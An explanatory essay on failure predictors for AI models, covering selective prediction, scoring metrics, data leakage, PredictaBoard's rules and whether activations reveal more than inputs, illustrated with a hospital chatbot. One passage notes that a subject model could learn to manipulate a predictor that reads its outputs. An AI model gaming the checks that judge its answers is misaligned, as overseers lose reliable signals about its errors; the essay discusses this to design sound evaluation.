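# What Information a Failure Predictor May Use About an AI Model

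## What is a failure predictor, and what could it look at?

A failure predictor is a system, separate from an AI model, that estimates the probability that the model will fail, or has failed, on a particular task. People who run the model can use these estimates to decide which answers to release and when to call in a human instead.

Suppose a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a hospital's chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A language model drafts a reply, and a second system estimates how likely the draft is to be correct before the patient sees it. If the estimate is, say, 0.8 or higher, the chatbot sends the reply. Otherwise, a nurse answers the question.

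The language model here is the *subject model*, whose failures the hospital wants to predict, and the second system is the failure predictor. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding and the patient should not combine them without a doctor's advice. Someone compares the draft with the ground truth and gives it a *correctness label* of right or wrong. The label applies only to that answer. Another model, or the same model on a second try, may get a different label on the same question.

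When the hospital has to decide, it has no label, because anyone who knew the correct answer could give it to the patient. It has labels only for old questions that someone has marked, and the predictor learns from those. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out the prediction of AI performance and safety as a research field, calls answering the question the "base" problem and predicting the outcome the "alt" problem. The two problems can overlap. A second system that knows pharmacology well could work out the answer itself and compare it with the chatbot's, which would make it as much a second chatbot as a predictor. How separate the two problems are depends on what the predictor is allowed to read.

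### What it could read

A failure predictor's *information set* is everything it may use when it makes a prediction. Two kinds of information are available before the chatbot runs, and four more become available while it runs.

1. The task: the patient's question, and anything a program can compute from it, such as its length, its topic or how rare the drug names are.
2. The subject's record on past tasks: labels from earlier questions, which might show that this model does badly on drug interactions.
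3. Activations before answering: the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing a task. Once the model has taken in the question, and before it has produced a word, a *probe* (a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations) can look for patterns that accompanied past errors.
4. The reasoning text, if the model writes out intermediate steps.
5. The answer, sometimes with the probabilities the model gave to the words in it.
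6. Repeated answers: the hospital can put the same question to the model ten times and compare the replies. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) gives SelfCheckGPT as an example of a detector that works this way.

The choice matters because the same model can look predictable or erratic depending on what information the predictor uses. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. The first system's performance depends on how winding the road is, the second's depends on fog, and the next two are affected by both. No simple rule based on these features predicts how the remaining two perform. A predictor given only a fog report would be excellent for the second system and useless for the first.

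A prediction is *anticipative* if it comes before the subject model runs on the task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls predictors that use the model's output "reactive", and acknowledges that predicting is easier after seeing the output. Predictors that read activations fall between the two, because the model has to process the question to produce activations but need not answer it. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores language models together with their failure predictors, uses "anticipative" only for predictions made before the model receives the task, although its rules also allow predictors that read activations.

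Anticipating failure before the model runs makes it possible to skip tasks the model is very unlikely to complete. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment with versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, on reformatting messy data. A small predictor used features of the task and of the model to estimate the chance of success, and the experimenters refused every task with an estimate below 1%. These refusals avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining tasks was 69.2%, compared with 55.2% when no tasks were refused.

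Three names for failure predictors recur in the literature. An *assessor* learns from a subject's past results and does not read the subject's answer. A *verifier* checks the content of an answer, for example by looking up warfarin and ibuprofen in a drug database. A *monitor* checks a deployed model for harmful or unwanted behaviour, so the outcome it predicts may have little to do with correctness. If a reply is medically sound but discloses another patient's records, the verifier should accept it and the monitor should flag it.

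### Refusing to answer

The hospital's rule of releasing some answers and withholding others is an example of *selective prediction*, which means answering only when the estimated chance of error is low enough and abstaining otherwise. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which could be smudged or worn, and looked for the system with the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. A second paper by Chow, from 1970, assigned a penalty to rejection, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026).

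Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of d, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. Releasing the answer has an average loss of 1 − p, so the hospital should release it whenever p is greater than 1 − d. If calling the nurse is a fifth as bad as misinforming the patient, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) supplied the vocabulary that later work on language models uses. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g), in which f produces an answer and g decides whether to accept it. In the hospital, the chatbot is f, and the failure predictor with its threshold is g. *Coverage* is the average value of g, the share of cases that get an answer. *Risk* is the average loss on the accepted cases. If the hospital releases C correct and E wrong answers out of N questions, coverage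 is (C + E)/N and risk is E/(C + E).

Suppose the predictor gives ten draft replies these probabilities of being right: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. A doctor later checks all ten and finds four wrong, the ones given 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

| Release if probability is at least | Answers released | Wrong among them | Coverage | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
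| 0 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 2 |

The chatbot is the same in every row. Patients see fewer errors only because they see fewer answers, and two of the answers withheld in the last row were correct. Risk also doesn't always fall as the hospital withholds more answers. At a threshold of 0.70, it releases five answers, one of them wrong, and risk goes back up to 20%. Almost any method can look more accurate by refusing more, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage.

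The 0% in the last row is weak evidence of a low error rate because it comes from only four answers. If the true error rate above that threshold were 30%, all four would still be correct about a quarter of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each threshold on a separate set of marked questions and puts an upper confidence bound on it, then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the user's limit.

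A good threshold may not exist. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for some distributions of cases, any learner that guarantees zero errors must refuse every case, even when a perfect rule for the task exists and the classifiers are as simple as a straight-line boundary. They conclude that very low risk may in general require very low coverage.

### Scoring a predictor

Several measures of a predictor's quality are in use, and they can disagree. The ten replies are enough to show how each works.

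*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. Six right and four wrong replies make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong reply. The predictor gives the right reply the higher probability in 21 of them, so AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

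The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. For the ten replies, it is 0.147. A predictor that always gave the model's overall accuracy q would score q(1 − q), here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Because this baseline depends on the model's accuracy, raw Brier scores for different models are hard to compare. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also use a version by the statistician Robert Winkler, which rescales the score so that the constant guess gets 0 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

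A predictor may be unable to achieve a Brier score of zero, however much information it has. If the model's success on a question is random, with a 70% chance of a right answer on each attempt, the best possible prediction is 0.7, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

*Calibration error* is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To compute it, an evaluator groups predictions by stated probability. The top four replies have an average stated probability of 0.875, and all four were right, so the gap is 0.125. The gap is 0.05 for the middle four and 0.25 for the bottom two. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives a calibration error of 0.12, although ten cases are far too few for a reliable estimate.

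A predictor can rank replies well and still give bad probabilities. Halving all ten numbers leaves AUROC at 0.875, because the order does not change, but raises the Brier score to 0.26, which is worse than the constant guess. No reply would then reach 0.5, so the hospital would release nothing under its 0.8 rule. This does little harm to a user who can reset the threshold on marked data, but a great deal to one who takes the stated probabilities at face value.

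The *accuracy-rejection curve* describes the model and the predictor together. It plots accuracy on the answered cases against the share of cases refused. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on all cases and, by convention, ends at 100% when the system refuses everything. A hospital can use it to find the largest share of questions the system may answer without exceeding a tolerated error rate. In the example, that share is 60% if the hospital tolerates 20% error and 40% if it tolerates only 10%. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this share the predictably valid region.

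These operating points are more informative than AUROC for a deployment decision, as *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) argues. One of its experiments gave science questions to Qwen-7B, a small open model, and compared two confidence scores, one based on the average likelihood of the answer's words and the other on having the model verify its own answer. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 36.9% with the likelihood score and 27.1% with self-verification. The difference was far greater for a user who would accept at most 10% error, with coverage rising from 0.9% of the questions to 46.3%. The benefit did not fully carry over to a second test, on common misconceptions, where another likelihood score beat self-verification.

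The more accurate of two models can also be the less predictable one. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two systems that answer the same questions. System A gets 66% right, and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132 (lower is better). System B gets only 50% right, but its assessor scores 0.029. The difference in accuracy does not explain this gap, because a constant guess would score 0.224 for A and 0.25 for B. A's assessor removes about two-fifths of that error, and B's removes nearly nine-tenths. At error tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%, System B can safely take on more of the questions than System A.

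That makes B the better choice for a hospital with a nurse on call. If nobody is there to take the refused questions, A is better because it gets more of them right. Predictability cannot be the only goal, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. *PredictaBoard* therefore ranks pairs by the accuracy-rejection curve instead of by the assessor's score alone.

### ALERT and the assessors

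Early reject mechanisms mostly relied on the subject's own output. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, by Garris and Wilson at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared two mechanisms for hand-printed text, both of which could work only after the classifier had run. One put a threshold on the classifier's strongest output, and the other used a second neural network, trained on all the outputs, to accept or reject the result.

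*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), predicts failures from the input instead. Their method, ALERT, starts from a set of images and a record of how well a vision system did on each. It describes each image by 14 generic features, such as colour and texture, and trains a standard classifier or regression model to predict the system's accuracy from them. ALERT can then estimate the system's accuracy on a new image without running the system. The researchers tested ALERT on systems that label the regions of a picture, recover the geometry of a room or predict how memorable an image is, training it on half the images and testing it on the other half.

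ALERT did better than chance on these tasks, though by a smaller margin on memorability, where the vision system already used many of the same features. When a system had its own confidence measure, that measure often did better than ALERT. Zhang and colleagues expected this, since a system's confidence reflects its inner workings, but such a measure is specific to each system and is available only after the system has run. Adding the two scores together predicted failure better than either one alone, so the image held some information about failure that the system's confidence had missed.

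They also scored the systems, giving one point for a correct decision, minus half a point for a wrong one and zero for a refusal. On the ten hospital replies, releasing everything would earn 4 points and refusing the two least likely would earn 5. In the vision experiments, ALERT raised the score by up to seven times. The gain depends heavily on the penalty for a wrong decision. In one application ALERT helped for any penalty between 0.14 and 9 points, but in another it helped only between 0.41 and 0.67. Outside those ranges, answering everything or refusing everything scored best.

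Zhang and colleagues also applied ALERT to classifiers that detect attributes such as "wearing sunglasses", and tested them on categories absent from their training. ALERT predicted failures better than the classifiers' own confidence did on most of the datasets. But in this experiment ALERT used the classifiers' outputs as its features, so the result is not evidence for prediction from images alone. The advantage came from training on past failures.

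Zhang and colleagues consider the objection that the training used to predict failures could instead be used to improve the vision system. They answer that knowing an output is wrong usually reveals little about the right one, because an image has a huge number of possible labellings and ruling out one leaves nearly all of them. This answer is much weaker for yes-or-no questions, where knowing that "yes" is wrong is enough to know the right answer. For such cases, they suggest that ALERT may only identify images on which the system's response is untrustworthy, such as a black-and-white photograph when the question is whether something is red.

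The word "assessor" came eight years later. In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) objected that AI evaluation reduces test results to averages, which don't show how a particular system will behave on a particular new problem. They proposed training an assessor, a model that learns from the individual results to estimate the probability of each outcome, given a profile of the system and a description of the situation. They wanted every deployed AI system to come with an assessor.

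An assessor in this sense can cover many subject models at once and can predict toxicity or safety as readily as correctness. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) adds that an outside auditor can build one because it is separate from the subject model. The auditor needs the subject model's marked result for each test question, which benchmark reports that give only an average do not include.

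## What makes a piece of information legitimate to use?

Developers train a failure predictor on files of old questions and their marks. These files usually contain other information too, which may include the correct answers, graders' notes and patients' complaints. The hospital will have none of these when a new question arrives, so a predictor that uses them in testing will look more accurate than it can be in use.

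This problem is called *leakage*. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The target is what a model has to predict, here the correctness label. The definition depends heavily on the word "legitimately", and there is no general list of legitimate features. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) sorts leakage into eight types but does not subdivide illegitimate features, because judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the particular problem.

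### The moment of prediction

Predictions about the future allow a clear test of legitimacy. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, assume that a model makes its prediction at a time t and that the outcome becomes known only later. Every feature must then have the value it had at t. Their simplest example of a violation is a model that "predicts" sickness from the number of days a person has missed work, when the missed days are a result of the sickness.

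The rule is hard to follow when records keep changing. The same researchers once tried to predict which companies would buy IBM products from the text of the companies' websites. They had only the current websites, not the versions from before the purchases. The word "Websphere", the name of an IBM product, appeared on the sites of companies that had already bought it. The researchers deleted the obvious words and warned that subtler traces of the purchases might remain.

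Averages can also include information from after the time of the prediction. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts students' results from their activity in online courses, states the rule formally. If R is the set of records about a case and τ(r) is the time of record r, the features at time t must be a function only of {r ∈ R : τ(r) ≤ t}. The developer therefore has to discard the later records before computing any totals. Suppose the hospital calculates in December how often nurses corrected the chatbot on heart drugs that year, and attaches the figure to a question from March. The figure then includes nine months of corrections that nobody had in March.

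An average can contain the label. If only one question in the file mentions a rare drug, the chatbot's "accuracy on questions about this drug" is just its mark on that question, 0 or 1. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) discusses this problem for any statistic that replaces a category with its average outcome. Leaving the question's own mark and all test-set marks out of the calculation fixes the problem.

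Kaufman and colleagues recommend a way of managing data, followed by what they call a learn-predict separation. For the hospital, this means checking that the system predicts using only information that is legitimate for the question at hand, and learns only from examples that reveal nothing about the test labels.

These mistakes are common among professional researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that together found errors in 329 papers, and leakage was a problem in every field. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Every paper they reviewed that reported complex models beating logistic regression, a much older method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers alone. A developer can make such errors easier to find by recording when each feature becomes available, as *A Leakage-Aware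 Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) does, so that outsiders can check.

### Five cases

The hospital's predictor may use the chatbot's draft because the draft exists by the time the predictor has to decide. An anticipative predictor may not use it, since it has to decide before the draft is written. The following five items are harder to classify or easier to include by accident.

The **reference answer** is not legitimate to use. A test file stores it beside the question, but the hospital doesn't have it for a new question. Anything computed from the reference answer, such as a score for how closely the draft resembles it, is also illegitimate.

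**A grader's comments** contain the verdict, because the grader writes them after comparing the draft with the ground truth. Deleting the word "wrong" may not remove it. In a 2008 contest to detect pneumonia from hospital records, the organisers deleted only the pneumonia codes, so patients who had no other condition were left with a record flagged as medical but listing no condition. Rosset and colleagues, who won, estimated that this trace alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, while the runner-up's whole entry scored 0.83. Their own entry scored 0.88 even without a feature built to exploit the trace, apparently because their software had found the pattern by itself. Graders who write more about wrong answers would leave a similar trace in the length of their comments.

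**Later user corrections.** A patient may write back that a pharmacist disagreed with the chatbot. This is strong evidence of an error, but it arrives after the hospital has sent the reply, so it can't inform the decision to send it. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar problem in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The correction becomes legitimate if the hospital is making a different decision, such as whether to contact other patients who received the same advice. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) makes the general point that the same dataset can be faulty for one task and valid for another.

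Near-duplicate questions can let a predictor copy marks from the training set to the test set, even when each feature is legitimate. For example, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" may be in the training set and "Is ibuprofen OK if I'm on warfarin?" in the test set. Suppose the chatbot gets 70% of questions right, and 40% of test questions have a near-duplicate in the training set, always with the same mark. A predictor that copies the near-duplicate's mark and otherwise says "right" will be correct 82% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7) without having learned anything that applies to a new question. But if patients keep asking the same things, the repeats belong in the test. Kapoor and Narayanan make this exception for claims about data with the same dependence between cases.

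**Other models' results on the same question.** If eight of ten other chatbots got the warfarin question wrong, it is probably hard. But we can only know they got it wrong if someone has marked their answers against the ground truth. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) objects that methods which estimate difficulty from other models' results therefore cannot rate a question nobody has marked. Its method tests a new model on a small reference set of marked questions, then combines those marks with features of the new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. On familiar kinds of question, this worked about as well as an assessor trained on the new model's full results, though all the assessors did worse on unfamiliar kinds.

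The other models' unmarked answers are legitimate to use, because the hospital can put the patient's question to three more chatbots and see whether they agree, though it has to run them. Marks on the other models' answers could also be legitimate for a developer who wants to estimate a new model's score on an old benchmark, where the marks already exist.

### PredictaBoard's rule

Pacchiardi and colleagues set a stricter rule for *PredictaBoard*. An assessor may read the question and the subject's activations on that question, but not the subject's output. They accept that a predictor could use the output without comparing it to the ground truth, but they bar it to remove implicit reliance on the ground truth, to make the assessor robust to manipulation by the subject, and to avoid wasting computation on tasks where the subject will predictably fail.

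A correctness label comes from comparing the draft with the ground truth, and the hospital has only the draft. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) draws a similar distinction between features that leak an outcome and features that define it. Doctors can properly diagnose an illness from the measurements in its official definition, but a model given those measurements may learn little beyond the definition.

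A predictor needs the correct answer to mark the subject's draft, and a language model trained on a public benchmark may have memorised the answer key. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls this parametric leakage and notes that cleaning the dataset does not remove it. A predictor that has memorised the key and can see the draft can mark it perfectly on the benchmark but be useless on a new question. Barring the predictor from seeing the subject's outputs does help here, because the key alone does not reveal what the subject answered.

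The rule leaves two gaps. First, *PredictaBoard* publishes each subject's result on every question, so a later language model could memorise those results and predict them without seeing any output. Second, the rule permits reading activations, and a language model computes the probabilities for its first output word from its activations at the end of the prompt. If it answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, a probe can read that letter before the model prints it. The rule keeps the answer out more effectively when the model has to write out its reasoning first.

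Manipulation is a real risk when a model can learn what kind of answer the predictor accepts. The risk is much smaller when the model's results were recorded before anyone built the predictor, as in *PredictaBoard*. Saving computation matters if the hospital wants to skip questions the chatbot is likely to get wrong, but not if the chatbot will draft a reply to every question anyway. Avoiding manipulation and saving computation are sensible reasons to prefer an input-only predictor in some settings, but neither shows that reading the output is leakage.

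Pacchiardi and colleagues also say their rule makes the benchmark representative of the real world, where the ground truth is unknown. But people usually have the output by the time they must decide whether to trust it. The paper lists verifiers as a possible extension and says *PredictaBoard* can also evaluate uncertainty methods, some of which compare several outputs. The ban is best read as a condition of one competition, not as a general standard of legitimacy.

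### Predicting or verifying?

A language model that knows pharmacology might reject any draft that disagrees with its own answer. Whether this is cheating depends on what the model's score is meant to measure.

If the claim is that the hospital will catch more bad replies, the system can legitimately use its own knowledge, because it will have the same knowledge when the hospital uses it as it had in the test. But the test questions must be ones it could not have memorised, and the safest choice is questions written after its training data ended.

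A verifier's high score is almost no evidence that the chatbot it grades is predictable. Suppose a chatbot answers pharmacology questions by picking one of four options at random. A predictor that reads only the question can do no better than give every answer a 25% chance of being right. A verifier that sees the chatbot's answers and knows the correct options will grade every answer accurately, and would do the same for any other chatbot. Its score measures its knowledge of pharmacology rather than how well it can predict when this chatbot fails.

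A third possible claim is that the verifier could supervise a chatbot more capable than itself. The overall score can be misleading evidence for this claim, because most of the successes may come from questions the verifier could have answered alone. An evaluator can ask the verifier to answer each question without seeing the draft, then measure how well it judges drafts on the questions it got wrong. If it does no better than chance on those, there is little reason to trust it with questions beyond its own ability.

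On yes-or-no questions, a verifier that compares the draft with its own answer judges the draft correctly exactly when its own answer is correct. If it answers 90% of the questions correctly, it will judge 90% of the drafts correctly, even with no insight into the chatbot.

### The completeness argument

Zhang and colleagues considered the objection that anyone able to predict a system's failures could have built a better system. For yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic supports this objection.

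Suppose the chatbot is right on 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the failure predictor correctly predicts whether it is right in 950 cases. The hospital keeps the answers predicted to be right and flips the rest. Flipping a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right, so the final answer is correct whenever the prediction is. The hospital now has 95% correct answers, and with the same predictor accuracy it would have 95% whatever the chatbot's own accuracy was.

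Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives the opposite of the correct answer whenever a question contains the word "unless". A predictor can spot that word before the chatbot runs, without knowing any medicine, and the hospital can then flip the chatbot's answer. So barring a failure predictor from reading outputs doesn't prevent its prediction from revealing the correct answer once someone combines it with the chatbot's reply.

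Zhang and colleagues cite a formal version of the argument from biometrics, the recognition of people by features such as fingerprints. In *An Introduction to Biometric-completeness*, Phillips and Beveridge (2009) studied measures of the quality of a biometric sample and showed that finding the perfect quality measure for any algorithm is equivalent to finding a perfect algorithm for verifying identity. They also concluded that no single quality measure can be universally perfect. These results don't rule out useful imperfect measures.

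A predictor can also be useful without giving any reason to flip an answer. Suppose the chatbot has an 85% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 55% chance on the other half, and the predictor knows which half each question is in. Overall accuracy is 70%, and flipping answers would lower it, since every answer is more likely right than wrong. But if the hospital sends the harder half to a nurse, the chatbot's accuracy on the rest is 85%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an answer in a binary task can be untrustworthy without probably being wrong.

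"Predicting Failures of Vision Systems" gives other reasons why a predictor might beat chance even when the original system is well built. Some vision systems do not learn from data. Others look at small patches of an image, while ALERT, the paper's failure predictor, uses features of the whole image that would be hard to add to those systems. Most training procedures reward a classifier for correct labels, not for being less confident when it is likely to fail.

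The argument weakens when there are more possible answers. If a predictor misjudges 5% of the same chatbot's right answers and 5% of its wrong ones, it accepts 665 right answers and rejects 285 wrong ones. The hospital replaces each rejected answer with a random choice from the remaining options.

| Possible answers | Rejected wrong answers put right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 285 | 95% |
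| 4 | 95 | 76% |
| 10 | about 32 | about 70% |
| Unlimited | about 0 | about 67% |

Replacing answers gains the hospital almost nothing when there are ten options, and leaves it with fewer right answers when the options are unlimited, because it discards 35 right answers and corrects almost none of the wrong ones. Withholding the rejected answers would still be worthwhile, because about 98% of the 680 answers the predictor accepts are right.

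With many options, it matters whether the predictor reads the answer. A predictor that reads only the question gives the same estimate whichever option the chatbot picks. One that also reads answers can judge all ten options, and the hospital can use the option the predictor rates highest. Even if the predictor judged each option correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would accept the right option and reject the other nine on only about 60% of questions (0.95 to the tenth power). Its accuracy may also be lower on options the chatbot would never have chosen, because it was trained only on the chatbot's actual answers.

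An accurate predictor can still be legitimate. But anyone who reports that a predictor is 95% accurate on a yes-or-no benchmark should also report how accurate the subject's answers become when the ones predicted to be wrong are flipped. If that is far above the subject's own accuracy, they should first check for leakage. If there is none, the hospital should use the flipped answers, since they are more often correct.

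### Splitting the data

A developer usually divides marked questions into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. *PredictaBoard* randomly divides MMLU-Pro, a large collection of exam-style questions, into these three sets. It then uses BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, to test on unfamiliar material. The two tests support different claims, and the top-ranking pairs of model and assessor differed between them.

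Randomly splitting questions into training and test sets can hide that a predictor works only on a narrow range of questions. Suppose a dataset contains 20 templates, such as "Is [drug A] safe with [drug B]?", with 50 questions made from each. The chatbot gets every question right on ten of the templates and every question wrong on the other ten. After a random split, the training set includes questions from all 20 templates, so the predictor can score an AUROC of 1 on the test set by memorizing which templates the chatbot fails on. On new templates, this information may not help, and the predictor may score 0.5. The score of 1 is useful to a hospital whose questions all follow those 20 templates, but most patients don't write questions that follow them.

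The remedy is to sort the questions into groups suited to the claim, then assign each whole group to one set.

| The predictor should work on | Keep entirely within one set |
|---|---|
| New questions of a familiar kind | Each question, with its paraphrases and all answers to it |
| New kinds of question | Each template |
| New subject areas | Each domain, such as heart drugs or paediatrics |
| Next year's questions | Each period, with training before testing |
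| New subject models | Each question and each subject model |

The last row matters for an assessor that covers many models. If one chatbot's mark on the warfarin question is in the training set and another's is in the test set, the assessor has learned from other models' results on a test question. *100 instances is all you need* avoids this by splitting both the questions and the models between the training and test sets. The only marks the assessor receives for a new model are those on the reference set.

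Finding the groups takes judgement. *bioLeak* (2026) explains that, for biomedical data, the results of a search for near-duplicates depend on how the developer represents the items and how similar two of them must be to count as a match. A search for shared words would miss "blood thinner" as a paraphrase of "warfarin". A very loose threshold would put every question about drugs in one group.

The developer should split the data before doing anything else with it. The test labels influence the predictor if the developer chooses features using the whole file, or picks the 0.8 threshold because it worked best on the test set. Dropping difficult cases also inflates the score. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of autism prediction that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. A hospital would make the same mistake if it tested only on questions where its graders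 agreed immediately.

Even careful developers will miss some leaks, especially when a predictor uses thousands of numbers. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, warns that adding features raises the chance of including an illegitimate one and makes it harder to examine each. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* suggests comparing results from a random split of the data with results from a split by date. A large gap may point to a leak, but it can also mean that patients have started asking about different things.

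Rosset and colleagues advise investigating any result that seems too good. In the pneumonia contest, they raised a model's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88 by treating the number of listed conditions as a set of categories instead of a quantity. Such a small change should not have helped that much. It did because "no conditions listed" had become its own category. They also recommend an early trial in real use. For example, the hospital could run the predictor on new questions for a month, store each estimate before anyone marks the reply, and compare the results with the original test.

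## Can activations or answers reveal anything the input does not?

Before a language model writes its first word, it calculates activations from the question and its weights (the numbers it learns in training). The same question and weights always give the same activations, so a failure predictor that knew the weights and had unlimited computing power could learn nothing from the activations that it couldn't work out from the question. Real predictors lack at least one of these advantages, so activations can help them.

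In an example with 800 of the hospital's marked questions, half are easy and half are hard. The chatbot gets 90% of the easy ones right and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. It recalls the fact it needs on a quarter of the hard questions and gets 90% of those right. It gets 10% of the other hard questions right. A probe can detect from the activations whether recall succeeded.

| What the predictor knows | What it predicts | Brier score |
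|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.6 for every question | 0.24 |
| Whether the question is easy or hard | 0.9 if easy, 0.3 if hard | 0.15 |
| The same, and whether recall succeeded | 0.9 if easy or recalled, 0.1 otherwise | 0.09 |
| Whether the answer is right | 1 or 0 | 0 |

The q(1 − q) rule that gives 0.24 for the constant guess gives 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.21 for the hard ones, for an average of 0.15. When the predictor also has information about recall, every group has an accuracy of either 90% or 10%, so every group contributes 0.09. The last row assumes a perfect check of the answer, as if by an infallible pharmacist.

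### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty about an outcome Y by its *entropy*, H(Y). A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X, and the *mutual information* between the two is the reduction:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Let Y be the correctness label, X the question and f(X) the activations. The *data processing inequality* states that

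I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Anyone who has the question X and knows the function f that maps it to the activations can compute f(X). They can therefore make any prediction from the question that they could make from the activations. Processing the question can discard information but can't add any.

In the example, the label has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing whether the question is easy or hard removes 0.30 bits, and also knowing whether recall will succeed brings the total removed to 0.50. This is consistent with the inequality because "easy or hard" is only a summary of the question. The full text and the weights together determine whether recall will succeed, so the full text must carry at least 0.50 bits about the label.

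Activations don't lose information about the question either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in a standard language model with randomly initialised weights, different prompts give different activations with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this. The researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activations. They also recovered 100 prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by running the model on candidate words until the activations matched. When activations identify the question exactly, the two sides of the inequality are equal. So if a probe fails, the activations may still contain the information in a form the probe can't read.

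*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) used the inequality to dispute a common interpretation of probe results. Researchers had trained probes to predict whether a word was a noun or a verb from the activations of BERT, another early language model. When a probe did well, they concluded that BERT had encoded grammar. The paper argued that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would teach us only about the language, not about BERT.

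The same objection applies to failure prediction. A probe that predicts the chatbot's errors with an AUROC of 0.8 may only be detecting whether a question names a rare drug, which a much simpler program could do from the text. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that activations might make information easier to extract, but they knew of only one possible attempt to define ease of extraction.

### Usable information

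That attempt was *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of someone who intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them.

Their measure, *V-information*, therefore depends on the reader. V is the set of predictors the reader is able to use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when given X, where the loss is −log of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without X. The usable information is the difference:

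I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V includes every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting the messages gives a human reader much more usable information about the plans without increasing the mutual information between the messages and the plans.

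The chatbot's calculation can make information usable to a failure predictor, as decryption does for that reader. Suppose a predictor can sort questions into easy and hard but can't work out from the text whether the chatbot will recall a fact, so it gets 0.30 usable bits from the question. If it can read both the difficulty and the recall signal from the activations, it gets 0.50 usable bits from them. Getting the other 0.20 bits from the question might take about as much computing as the chatbot itself does.

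*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman skill at board games by playing against itself. Its only inputs were the rules and a learning algorithm, both short to describe, so classical theories imply that its weights contain almost no information. Finzi and colleagues resolve this paradox by measuring what an observer with limited computing power can learn.

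Whether a model has an advantage over an outsider also depends on how much computation each uses. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) say that a model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. The same standard is useful for probes. A probe on activations is more impressive if only a full copy of the chatbot can match it than if a small text classifier can.

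### Predicting without the weights

An outside predictor usually lacks the model's weights, which matters even if it has unlimited computing power. The inequality treats the weights as fixed. If the predictor doesn't know them, the activations can reveal something about them, because activations depend on both the question and the weights.

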